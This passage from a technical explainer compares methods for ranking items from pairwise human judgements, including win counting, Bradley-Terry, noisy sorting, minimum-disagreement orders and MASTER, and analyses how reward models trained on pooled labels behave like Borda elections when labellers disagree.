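| Rajkumar and Agarwal's own method, based on support vector machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When every pair is weighted equally, the maximum-likelihood fit ranks items by Borda score, so whenever counting wins gives the right ranking, the fit does too. This explains the result in the fourth row, which they found surprising, that maximum likelihood still works where its model is false.

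Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and C 72% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. These probabilities satisfy the low-noise condition, and the Borda scores of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.35 and 0.34. Counting and Bradley-Terry both give the majority order A, B, C. Rank Centrality gives A, C, B, because its walk spends 68% of the time at A, 19% at C and 14% at B. Results against A, the strongest item, therefore get a lot of weight, and C did better than B against A, so the walk is almost three times as likely to move from A to C as from A to B. HodgeRank also wrongly puts C above B, because B's 90% loss rate against A counts heavily in log-odds.

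The matrix with 55% and 95% violates the low-noise condition but satisfies the generalised one. If results against C don't count, and each item's result against itself counts as one half, A scores 1.05, B 0.95 and C 0.50, so the scores rank the items in the majority order.

### Easy and hard opponents

In the cases so far, counting wins has done at least as well as fitting a Bradley-Terry model. That changes when some items face stronger opponents than others. For example, four items might have Bradley-Terry strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, with labellers mostly comparing the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other.

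| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 20 of 30 |
| B and C | B wins 4 of 6 |
| C and D | C wins 20 of 30 |

C has the most wins, with 22, followed by A with 20, B with 14 and D with 10. Ranking by the share of comparisons won puts A first, with 67%, but C still finishes above B, with 61% against 39%, because C mostly faced D while B mostly faced A. Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of each item's opponents and recovers strengths in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 for A, B, C and D. This removes the bias from uneven matchups, but the order of B and C still depends on just six labels.

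Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, tested a more extreme version in which simulated labellers ranked three to five items at a time, and 80% of the time all the items came from the same half of the true ranking. With 100 items, counting wins put 35.7% of pairs in the wrong order, even when the labels followed the extension of Bradley-Terry to longer rankings. Guessing would get 50% wrong, and fitting the model got 2.4% wrong.

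Much smaller imbalances can also reduce accuracy. In another of their simulations, 10,000 labellers each compared one pair, chosen nearly at random from 100 items, so each pair got about two labels. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method put in the wrong order. The method in the last column searches for the order that agrees with the most labels.

| Chance that the better item wins | Counting | Bradley-Terry | Best agreement |
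|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 55% to 95% for each label | 8.94 | 6.37 | 2.25 |
| 75–85% within each half of the ranking, 65–75% between halves | 12.52 | 8.65 | 1.66 |
| Bradley-Terry | 7.10 | 3.76 | 6.48 |

Bradley-Terry beat counting in all three cases, including the two where its assumptions were false. This is probably partly because Zhang and Chen used Shah and Wainwright's count, which adds up wins without dividing by the number of comparisons, so an item that happens to be compared more often collects more wins. Dividing would remove much of this noise, but not the effect of facing harder opponents.

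In the second row, the best items in the lower half win so often against their own half that their Borda scores exceed those of the worst items in the upper half. So counting and Bradley-Terry would both reverse about 2.8% of pairs even with unlimited, balanced labels.

Zhang and Chen also ranked 875 professional tennis players by their matches from 2000 to 2018. Only 7% of pairs had ever met, and strong players met one another more often because they survived to later rounds. Counting wins put David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray. Bradley-Terry put Murray fourth and left Ferrer out of the top ten, which is closer to most people's opinion. It also put Andy Roddick fifth, which Zhang and Chen consider too high because he had losing records against Andre Agassi and Juan Martín del Potro, who finished just below him. They attribute his ranking to his five wins in nine matches against Novak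 Djokovic, whom the model ranked first.

A model uses its curve to adjust for the strength of each item's opponents, so the adjustment can be wrong when labels contain slips. In the earlier example with five items and a 10% flip rate, Bradley-Terry wrongly ranked B above A. Ranking by win share correctly puts A first, with 89% against 69% for B, but only because A's one opponent was the weakest item. If A's true score were 2.5 instead of 4, B would be the better item, but A would still rank first by win share, with 84%.

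### Choosing pairs as the labels come in

Choosing opponents at random removes the bias, even if some items get many more comparisons than others. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm based on this idea. In each round, the algorithm compares every unplaced item with an opponent drawn at random from all the others and updates the item's win share. Once the margin of error on that share is small enough to show whether the item is in the top k, the algorithm places the item and collects no more labels for it.

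The number of comparisons needed is then roughly proportional to

Σ 1/(τ(i) − τ(k+1))² + Σ 1/(τ(k) − τ(i))²,

where the first sum runs over the top k items and the second over the rest. Items far from the cut add little to either sum. If the comparisons are fixed in advance, every item needs about as many as the items next to the cut. For n items with evenly spaced Borda scores, choosing pairs as the labels come in can cut the total by a factor of up to about n.

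Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the labels follow Bradley-Terry can reduce the number of comparisons an algorithm needs by at most a logarithmic factor, provided win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. This limit holds even though, under Bradley-Terry, each result gives information about every item's score. Any Borda scores that a matrix of win probabilities can produce also come from some Bradley-Terry matrix, whose items are essentially as hard to rank.

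The exception is when outcomes are nearly certain, where counting wins can take far more comparisons than necessary. If the better item always wins, a sorting algorithm can find the best of n items in about n log n comparisons. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs about n² log n if the Borda scores are evenly spaced, because it keeps comparing items with random opponents even after earlier results imply the answer. For 100 items, ignoring constants, that is 460 comparisons against 46,000. With ordinary human disagreement, few pairs are so clear, so the number of extra comparisons should be much smaller.

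Their simulations with ten items had the same pattern. Two algorithms designed for models like Bradley-Terry needed fewer comparisons than the one that counts wins only when some win probabilities were very close to 1. When the researchers replaced some of the probabilities with random numbers, both algorithms often failed, while the counting algorithm kept finding the best item. "Best" again means the highest Borda score, which favours counting when the probabilities no longer follow such a model.

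### Learning the curve from the labels

Those who can't choose the pairs can take a middle way and keep one score per item but drop the fixed curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and orders the compared pairs by the gap between their fitted scores. The higher-scored item's share of wins should rise with the gap. Where it falls, the method replaces the neighbouring shares that are out of order with their average. For example, if gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 have win shares of 60%, 72%, 68% and 90%, the second and third both become 70%. Joining the points gives a new curve. The method then alternates between adjusting the scores to fit the curve and redrawing the curve to fit the scores.

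The final ranking uses Borda scores computed from the fitted curve rather than the items' own scores, because the curve can have flat stretches, including one at 50%. Two items may therefore have different scores even though the labels don't show which is better. The two can then be ranked as tied.

The isotonic model learns the curve, so in principle it can handle a fixed but unknown flip rate by letting the curve level off below 100%. Unlike counting, it also accounts for the strength of opponents. But it needs labels that show the curve's shape. In the five-item example, the ordinary Bradley-Terry curve already matches all four win shares exactly, so there is nothing to correct and B stays above A. The model also can't represent the four-car matrix, or any other that needs more than one score per item.

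The extra freedom risks overfitting. In Yamasaki's simulations, too many updates made predictions for new pairs worse, even though updates never worsen the fit to the training data. The best results often came after redrawing the curve just once, so Yamasaki chose the number of updates by cross-validation. The search can also stop at scores that are not the best possible, as it can with a floor on the error rate.

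Yamasaki tested the model on one season each of English football, American baseball and men's tennis, holding back some pairs and predicting which side would do better. The model ranked these pairs more accurately than Bradley-Terry in most cases, partly because it predicted ties when there was too little data to separate two players. Its predicted win probabilities improved in football and baseball mainly when there was little training data, which suggests that it was curbing Bradley-Terry's extreme scores rather than fitting a better curve. In tennis, with 457 players and results for only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairs, the probabilities improved over a wider range of training sizes, and Yamasaki thinks the logistic curve itself may have been wrong for that data.

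## What can be recovered if the better item merely wins more often than not?

*Noisy sorting* assumes that a true order exists and that the better item wins each comparison with probability at least 1/2 + λ, where λ is a fixed margin. It does not need a score for each item, which even a model with a curve learned from the labels does. Braverman and Mossel (2007) introduced it in *Noisy sorting without resampling* for the case where every pair gets exactly one label and errors are independent. If λ is 0.2, the better item must have at least a 70% chance of winning. An item may have a 95% chance of beating the one ranked just below it and only a 70% chance of beating the worst item in the set, which the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models rule out.

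### Close pairs and distant pairs

The Bradley-Terry model does not guarantee such a margin. If 100 items are evenly spread over a score range of 5, the best beats the worst 99.3% of the time, but each item beats the one just below it only 51.3% of the time, so the largest λ that fits is 0.013.

Bradley-Terry is the more realistic model for close pairs. Brocai and Becker cite evidence that people disagree most on close pairs, and the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed on only about 65% of the hardest ones. A large set of items nearly always contains some pairs that people can barely tell apart.

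For distant pairs, noisy sorting is the safer assumption, because it only sets a minimum for the better item's margin. Random flips shrink that margin from λ to (1 − 2ε)λ but never remove it. But many of the proofs and algorithms use a stricter version, in which the better item wins every comparison with the same probability. This version fits someone who always judges correctly but sometimes clicks the wrong button, and it describes misjudgement poorly. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people compared how well captions matched images, and many of the pairs differed greatly in quality. Labellers agreed 95% of the time, and the majority was right on every pair. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulates people ranking texts by bias. It replaces the fixed 10% error rate of earlier simulations with one that depends on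 the gap between the texts, to better match subjective judgements.

### The order that contradicts the fewest labels

Under a constant error rate, finding the most likely order is a matter of counting. Suppose each label is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If an order contradicts D of the M labels, the probability of seeing those labels when that order is true is

p^(M−D) × (1 − p)^D.

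Each further contradiction multiplies this by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1, so the most likely order is the one that contradicts the fewest labels. The Marquis de Condorcet had this idea in 1785. According to *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994), he solved the problem for three items but became confused when there were more. Voting theorists often call the rule Kemeny's, after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 for other reasons.

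Here are ten labels on each pair of four items.

| Pair | Labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 to 3 | 4 |
| B over C | 8 to 2 | 6 |
| C over A | 6 to 4 | 2 |
| A over D | 6 to 4 | 2 |
| B over D | 9 to 1 | 8 |
| C over D | 7 to 3 | 4 |

No order agrees with all six majorities, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any order must overrule at least one majority in that cycle. An order that agreed with every majority would contradict only the 17 minority labels, and each overruled majority adds its margin to that count. The smallest margin in the cycle is 2, for C over A, so the best order is A, B, C, D, with 19 contradictions. The next best is B, C, A, D, with 21. If labels are right 70% of the time, the best order is (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, times as likely as the next best.

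Counting wins would put B first, with 20 wins to A's 17, mainly because B did well against D. Results against D don't affect how the minimum-disagreement order ranks A relative to B. For the same reason, given enough labels, this method recovers the majority order in the earlier example with win probabilities of 55% and 95%, where counting and Bradley-Terry both fail.

The most likely order needn't begin with the item most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best item. The four items above are an example, assuming all 24 orders were equally likely beforehand. At a 30% error rate, A has a 78% chance of being the best item and B has 19%. At a 45% error rate, B has a 41% chance and A has 37%, although A, B, C, D is still the most likely order. With labels this noisy, many orders remain plausible,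 and more of them begin with B than with A.

### Why the search is hard, and a way round it

Four items have 24 possible orders, ten have 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two quintillion. A single cycle is easy to break at its weakest link, but cycles in larger sets overlap, so overruling one majority may break several at once. Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that always does it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the number of items. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that for any chosen percentage, some polynomial-time method finds an order whose number of contradictions is within that percentage of the minimum. They also give fast exact methods for a special class of label tables.

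Braverman and Mossel avoid the NP-hardness by relying on the errors being random. The problem is NP-hard for the worst possible tables, which random errors rarely produce. An order that differs from the true one on *d* pairs fits the labels at least as well only if at least half of the labels on those pairs are wrong, which happens with probability at most e^(−2dλ²). When λ is 0.2 and *d* is 100, that bound is about 1 in 3,000. Many orders are far from the true one, but each is so unlikely to fit as well that all of them together can be ruled out.

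The best-fitting order is therefore close to the true one. An item's *displacement* is the number of places between its position in the ranking and its true position. Braverman and Mossel prove that, with high probability, the total displacement grows only in proportion to n, so the average displacement does not grow with the length of the list. The worst-placed item is off by at most a multiple of log n.

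This also narrows the search. Their algorithm inserts one item at a time into an order that is already the best for the items so far. After each insertion, no item has to move more than a constant multiple of log n places, so the algorithm only considers moves that short. If no item moves more than *k* places, the search takes about n² × 2^(6k) steps, which is polynomial in n when *k* is proportional to log n.

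However, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, calculate from the proof that this power is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2e)⁴, where *e* is the error rate. With 10% errors, it is about 270,000. The proof shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but the algorithm with that guarantee would take too long to run.

### When asking again gives the same answer

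How close any method can come to the true order depends on whether labeling a pair again produces an independent error. It doesn't in Braverman and Mossel's model, where each pair has only one label. The situation is the same if a second label always repeats the first, in which case Geissmann and colleagues call the errors *persistent*.

If the better item merely wins more often than not, recovering the exact order of a long list is practically impossible. When the error rate is constant, comparisons with other items give no evidence about which of two neighbours in the true order is better, because every other item lies above both or below both. The only evidence is the one label that compares them directly, and if that label is wrong, the order with the two swapped fits the labels better than the true order does. With 100 items and 10% errors, the probability that all 99 neighbouring pairs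 are labelled correctly is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 in 100,000. No method can recover the whole order more often than that on average.

With fresh errors, full recovery is possible, and Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found how many labels it takes when the program chooses each pair in light of earlier answers. For a long list, the number is close to

[1/I(e) + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))] × n log₂ n,

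where I(e) is the information in one label, measured in bits. The first term is the cost of identifying one order among all the possible ones. The second is the cost of making sure that no two neighbours are the wrong way round. The bracket is 2.28 when 10% of labels are wrong, 4.4 at 20%, 10.5 at 30% and 43 at 40%. For 100 items, if we ignore smaller terms, that is about 1,500 labels at a 10% error rate and 28,500 at 40%.

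*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) shows that asking every question a fixed number of times isn't enough to recover the exact order. If single labels are wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time. In a list of 10,000 items, that would still leave about 86 neighbouring pairs with the wrong result.

Human errors can be fresh or persistent. Slips are mostly fresh, because a new labeller is unlikely to repeat someone else's misclick. Errors from a mistaken belief, such as the one about salt and yeast, are persistent, and a shared bias persists even across labellers. But the theory of persistent errors doesn't cover shared biases well, because it assumes that errors on different pairs are independent and that each label is more likely right than wrong. A bias towards long answers violates both assumptions, because it affects many comparisons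 of the same answer in the same direction. It can move a long, poor answer up the ranking by much more than a multiple of log n places.

Persistent errors reduce accuracy, but they need not make computing time grow faster with the length of the list. RiffleSort, an algorithm by Geissmann and colleagues, sorts n items in time proportional to n log n, as ordinary sorting does. It inserts items in batches that double the length of the list, finds each item's approximate place with a search that tolerates errors, and then re-sorts locally to stop displacements from building up. It achieves the same bounds as Braverman and Mossel's order, and Geissmann and colleagues prove that no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires an error rate below 25% if the rate is the same for every pair, and below about 9% if rates vary and some may be close to zero. Many close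 pairs of chatbot answers would have error rates too high for either condition.

### How accuracy depends on the number of labels

Most tables have labels for only some of the pairs. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, consider N labels on randomly chosen pairs. They prove that in the worst case, the expected Kendall distance between the true order and the best possible estimate is proportional to

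n³ / (Nλ²),

up to a ceiling proportional to n². Dividing by the number of pairs shows that the share of pairs in the wrong order is proportional to n/(Nλ²). A list twice as long therefore needs twice as many labels for the same percentage of errors, and half the margin needs four times as many.

The formula is useless for the 100 items spread over a Bradley-Terry range of 5. With λ at 0.013 and an average of one label per pair, it gives a distance of more than a million, although there are only 4,950 pairs. The formula covers the case where every pair is as hard as the hardest one. Here, most pairs are far easier, and the hard ones are pairs of neighbouring items, whose order matters little.

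Finding the estimate that achieves the best rate again requires an impractical search, so Mao and colleagues also propose a faster method that addresses a weakness of counting wins. Suppose 10,000 items have one label per pair, with 10% errors. Moving up one place raises an item's expected number of wins by 0.8, while luck changes the number by about 30 either way. Counting therefore puts a typical item about 37 places from where it belongs. Nearly all of that luck comes from comparisons with items far away in the ranking, which give no information about the item's exact place.

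Their method starts by counting wins. When one item has far more wins than another, the method treats their order as settled and replaces the observed result with the estimated win probability. It keeps the observed results for the other pairs, then counts again and repeats, and each round removes more of the random error in the totals. The method comes within logarithmic factors of the best rate, but the proof requires the better item to win with the same probability in every pair. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (2024) removes that restriction with another fast method, whose guarantee also holds when the margin is very small.

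Another way to deal with tiny margins is to accept an approximate order. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, point out that if two items are exactly equal, a method that collects labels until one is clearly better will never stop. They accept any ranking in which each item beats every item below it with probability at least 1/2 − t, where *t* is a chosen tolerance. Their procedure for comparing two items stops when one is clearly ahead or when it reaches a maximum number of labels. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that maximum is about 740 labels per pair. For a list of *n* items, the total grows only slightly faster than n log n / t², but this relies on strong stochastic transitivity and a limit on how fast win probabilities can rise along the list. With no restriction on the win probabilities,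 the number of labels must grow as n².

### Sorting with human answers

Sorting algorithms save labels by inferring most of the order. Quicksort picks a random item, the pivot, compares every other item with it, and separates the winners from the losers. It then does the same within each group. If A beat the pivot and B lost to it, Quicksort places A above B without comparing them. It needs a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2.

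One wrong answer can corrupt many such inferences. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) prove in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* that the total displacement of Quicksort's output is at most twice the sum, over all wrong answers, of the number of places between the two items compared. Wrong answers about neighbours therefore do little harm. Under Bradley-Terry with roughly even spacing, errors on distant pairs are rare, and a single run leaves a total displacement proportional to the number of items. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

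Slips are much more damaging here. If 5% of answers are slips, about five of 100 items land on the wrong side of the first pivot. Quicksort never compares them with the items on the correct side, so a single run could leave the best item in the bottom half.

Maystre and Grossglauser advise sorting the items repeatedly until the budget for labels runs out, discarding the resulting rankings, and fitting Bradley-Terry to all the labels. If a wrong label misplaces an item in one run, the next run may place it correctly. However, the final ranking depends on the Bradley-Terry curve, because sorting compares some pairs far more often than others.

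They tested this on 6,120 animated images from a website where visitors choose which of two images better expresses an emotion. They fitted Bradley-Terry to the visitors' choices about happiness, treated the fitted order as the truth, and simulated new labels from it. Mergesort, a relative of Quicksort, needed about half as many labels as random pairs to reach the same accuracy. After a million labels, random pairs gave a total displacement 23% larger than Mergesort's and 14% larger than Quicksort's. The test was favourable because the simulated labels contained no slips.

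A second test used the actual choices of 5,000 people about 100 kinds of sushi, and treated a Bradley-Terry fit to all the data as the truth. As in the first test, sorting did noticeably better than choosing pairs at random. After one full sort of just under 1,000 comparisons, it was as accurate as methods that calculate which pair would be most informative. Those methods took several hours to choose 10,000 pairs, while sorting took a fraction of a second. Always asking about the two items whose order was most uncertain worked less and less well, because it kept choosing a few nearly tied pairs.

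### MASTER

The argument for minimum disagreement required every label to have the same chance of being wrong. Zhang and Chen show that the rule works without this condition, and call their version MASTER ("maximum score estimator"). Error rates may vary across labellers and pairs, as long as every labeller is more likely than not to favour the better item of any pair. For each pair, more labels are then expected to agree with the true order than to disagree with it. The true order therefore has the highest expected agreement over all pairs, and with enough labels the estimate approaches it.

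The assumption covers careless labellers and labellers who find different pairs difficult. It excludes someone with a consistently opposite preference, such as the person allergic to almonds.

MASTER involves the same NP-hard search. Zhang and Chen start with a smoothed version of the problem, in which a small change in an item's position changes the agreement only slightly, and gradually reduce the smoothing. They then try every rearrangement of each run of three adjacent items and keep any that agrees with more labels. This may miss the best order, but their proof requires only an order that agrees with the labels at least as well as the true one. The search found such an order in more than 95% of their simulations.

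MASTER is the method labelled "best agreement" in the earlier table for 100 items. The pattern is the same with 500 items, again with about two labels per pair. The figures are percentages of pairs in the wrong order.

| Chance that the better item wins | Counting | Bradley-Terry | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 55% to 95% for each label | 4.90 | 3.10 | 0.49 |
| 75–85% within each half of the ranking, 65–75% between halves | 6.70 | 5.39 | 0.32 |
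| Bradley-Terry | 3.08 | 1.75 | 3.02 |

Zhang and Chen attribute the first two results to violations of strong stochastic transitivity. This is right for the second row but doubtful for the first, where each label's win probability is drawn at random and averages 75% for every pair. With one pair per labeller, these labels look exactly like labels with a constant error rate of 25%, which satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Counting and Bradley-Terry would find the right order with enough balanced labels. They do worse here because, as in the example with 10,000 items, results against distant opponents add noise without helping to separate neighbours.

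MASTER also has an advantage in both rows because neighbours are at least as easy to tell apart as distant items. Human labels are probably closer to the third row, at least when misjudgements are the main source of error.

MASTER can be the better choice when impressions of some items fluctuate much more than impressions of others. In one version of the earlier simulation with rankings of three to five items, impressions of the better half of the items fluctuated ten times as much as impressions of the worse half. The extension of Bradley-Terry to longer rankings put 20.4% of pairs in the wrong order, while MASTER put 8.9% in the wrong order. When the extension's assumptions held, it got 2.4% of pairs wrong and MASTER got 5.8% wrong.

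On the tennis results, the two methods produced different orders, with a Kendall's tau of 0.47 between them. MASTER ranked Rafael Nadal above Roger Federer, whom he beat in 24 of their 40 matches, while Bradley-Terry ranked Federer higher. MASTER also moved Andy Roddick from fifth place to eleventh and put Lleyton Hewitt fifth. Zhang and Chen find these changes sensible given the players' head-to-head records, but MASTER is designed to agree with those records, and nobody knows the true order.

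### An order without gaps

Minimum disagreement gives only an order. It returns A, B, C whether A wins 51% or 99% of its comparisons. On the sushi data, MASTER puts medium-fatty tuna and fatty tuna in the top two places, but the ranking doesn't show that people who ranked both were split 51 to 49.

Without gaps, we also can't order two items that labellers never compared unless a chain of wins links them. In the earlier five-item example, minimum disagreement avoids Bradley-Terry's mistake of placing B above A, but only because it can't order the two. The labels put A above W, but every position for A above W contradicts the same number of labels.

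## What ranking results when labellers want different things?

Noisy sorting assumes that one true order exists and that labels tend to agree with it. When labellers want different things, there may be no such order, but a fitting program will still return a ranking. There is a theorem describing the ranking that the Bradley-Terry model produces in this case.

### A fitted model as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all labellers' pooled labels ranks items by Borda score, regardless of why the labels conflict. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each item any score.

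The proof is the earlier argument about balanced comparisons. At the best fit, each item's expected wins equal its observed wins, so an item with more wins must have a higher score. The argument still holds with a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when an item always wins.

Training a reward model on pooled labels is in effect an election under Borda's rule, with the labellers as voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under this rule can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example of four cake recipes, B wins with a Borda score of 0.80 against 0.60 for A. If the sixty people who prefer A, B, C, D instead report the order A, D, C, B, B's score falls to 0.40 and A wins.

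The result also depends on which other items are in the pool. Without recipes C and D, A beats B by 60 to 40. Keeping C and D but adding seven near-copies of B also puts A first, by 0.60 to 0.59, if people choose between the copies at random, because B is now compared mostly with its own copies and A. Near-copies are likely when one AI system writes all the answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss makes it robust to near-copies.

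Drawing some items more often than others has a similar effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs whose two answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. The fit then ranks answers by their chance of beating another draw from that distribution, which is a weighted Borda score. In the paper's example, half the people value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Labellers err as Bradley-Terry predicts, so Answer 1 beats Answer 2 49.8% of the time. But Answer 1 beats Answer 3 57% of the time, while Answer 2 beats it only 52% of the time. Answer 2 therefore ranks first if Answer 3 makes up 2% of the draws, and Answer 1 ranks first if it makes up 4%. Collecting more labels can't remove this dependence on how often each answer is drawn. If labellers mostly compare strong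 items with other strong items, the weighted Borda score no longer describes the fit, because different items face different opponents.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often sampling affects the ranking. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each answer option, then calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could change the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the draws was enough. Respondents never compared two options directly, so the win probabilities came from a model of the survey answers, and the 20% is only a rough guide to what would happen with real labels.

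### Strong and weak preferences count the same

Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-admissions chatbot shows what an election of this kind leaves out. Suppose that 80% of its users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of benefit when it mentions the Pell Grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

If users label without error, only 20% of labels favour mentioning it, and the fitted gap is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The gap would be the same whether the poorer students gained 1,000 units or a tenth of a unit.

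An item's Borda score is the share of other items that each person ranks below it, averaged over people. So someone who finds an answer slightly worse than the rest lowers its score as much as someone who would be seriously harmed by it.

Labelling errors restore some of the lost information. If each user errs as Bradley-Terry predicts on this scale of benefit, the richer users, who barely mind the grant being mentioned, favour mentioning it 27% of the time, and the poorer users almost always do. About 42% of all labels then favour mentioning it, and the fitted gap shrinks to −0.34. The gap can't become positive however much the poorer users gain, because they already favour mentioning the grant almost every time.

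Pooled labels recover the order of average benefit if people's independent deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every item. That condition fails here because people differ far more over the grant than over ordinary advice.

Bradley-Terry can fail to rank items by average benefit even when the majority in every pair prefers the item with the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three items. The first gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest 0, the second gives 90% a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority in each pair prefers the item with the higher average. But the second item beats the third 90% of the time, which gives it a higher Borda score than the first (0.65 against 0.60), so Bradley-Terry ranks it first.

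No other method can always solve the problem from comparisons alone, because an allergy to almonds and a mild dislike of them can produce the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for labellers who never err, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to labellers whose errors follow any continuous curve, including Bradley-Terry's. Grades would reveal the difference only if everyone used the same scale.

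Strength is also lost when robot policies are compared across trials instead of by people, as in *AnyRank*. Bradley-Terry counts a policy's frequent narrow wins as heavily as its large losses. *AnyRank* notes that the model makes more sense for sports such as football, where nobody can measure ability directly, than for running, where one can average the times. Chatbot answers are closer to football because their quality is hard to measure directly.

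Losing information about preference strength can also favour a compromise that few people are enthusiastic about. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of people value short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another third at 4, 1 and 0, and the last third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score. If nobody errs, medium summaries beat each alternative two-thirds of the time. With Bradley-Terry errors, they win only 50.3% of the time, because people who slightly prefer them often choose the alternative.

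### Cycles and lotteries

Three equal groups with the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce the cycle described earlier, in which Bradley-Terry and Borda give all three items the same score. With unequal groups, different rules give different answers. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of labellers, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75%, and C beats A 60%.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
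| Majority order | None exists |
| Fewest contradicted labels | A, B, C |
| Borda and Bradley-Terry | B, A, C |
| Nash learning and minimax winner | A 50%, C 30%, B 20% |

The Bradley-Terry fit gives B a 52% chance of beating A, when B actually wins 35% of the time.

Nash learning treats the problem as a game, an approach that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) credits to Munos and colleagues. Two players each name an item, and a random labeller picks the winner by choosing the item they prefer. Players may choose at random, and the solution is a lottery over items that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example, the lottery gives B the smallest share, although B has the highest Borda score. If a player chose B more often, an opponent could win more than half the time by always choosing A. Swamy and colleagues (2024) train AI systems using a *minimax winner*, which is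 a lottery whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. In this symmetrical game, the minimax winner is the same as the Nash solution.

A chatbot can carry out a lottery because it already generates its answers partly at random, but a lottery has no obvious use in a public ranking. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities when one item beats all the others. In the cake example, it chooses recipe A every time, so the forty people with an almond allergy never get a cake they can eat. But adding near-copies of B can't change this result, since A beats them too.

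### Voting axioms and distortion

One way to choose between the rules is to list properties a good rule should have. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one item to another, the rule ranks the preferred item higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of items, the rule returns that ranking.

According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a Bradley-Terry model with unrestricted scores satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency, even when labellers compare every pair equally often. Both results follow from the Borda theorem. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, anyone who ranks *b* above a third item also ranks *a* above it, so *a* has the higher Borda score. In the cake recipe example, the majority order puts A first, but the fitted model puts B first.

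Actual reward models cannot give every answer an arbitrary score. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes findings that a reward computed as a weighted sum of an answer's features can violate even a unanimous preference after optimal training. The same weights have to fit every pair, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability* treats agreement with both unanimous and majority preferences as an obvious requirement for a final ranking. The requirement is hard to dispute for unanimous preferences, but a baker who knew about the allergies might reasonably reject the majority order.

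Another way to compare rules is by how much average benefit they can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the highest average benefit available and the average benefit the method achieves. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, a distortion of about β/2, where β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If β is 10, Nash learning could achieve as little as about a fifth of the available benefit. The bound grows with β because very reliable labellers reveal little about how strong their preferences are.

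Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a worse guarantee, and an exponentially worse one when training must keep the model close to its starting point. If the pairs aren't independent draws from one distribution, its distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and either method can do better on a particular set of items. With the allergy values given earlier, Nash learning chooses recipe A, with an average benefit of 2.4, while Borda chooses B, with 5.8.

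### What it takes to find the groups

An AI developer could avoid a single ranking by training a model for each group, but that requires finding out who wants what. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what can be learned from anonymous labels when labellers must always choose one answer. A 70/30 split can come from error or from settled tastes. It can also arise when 40% of people prefer one answer and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random.

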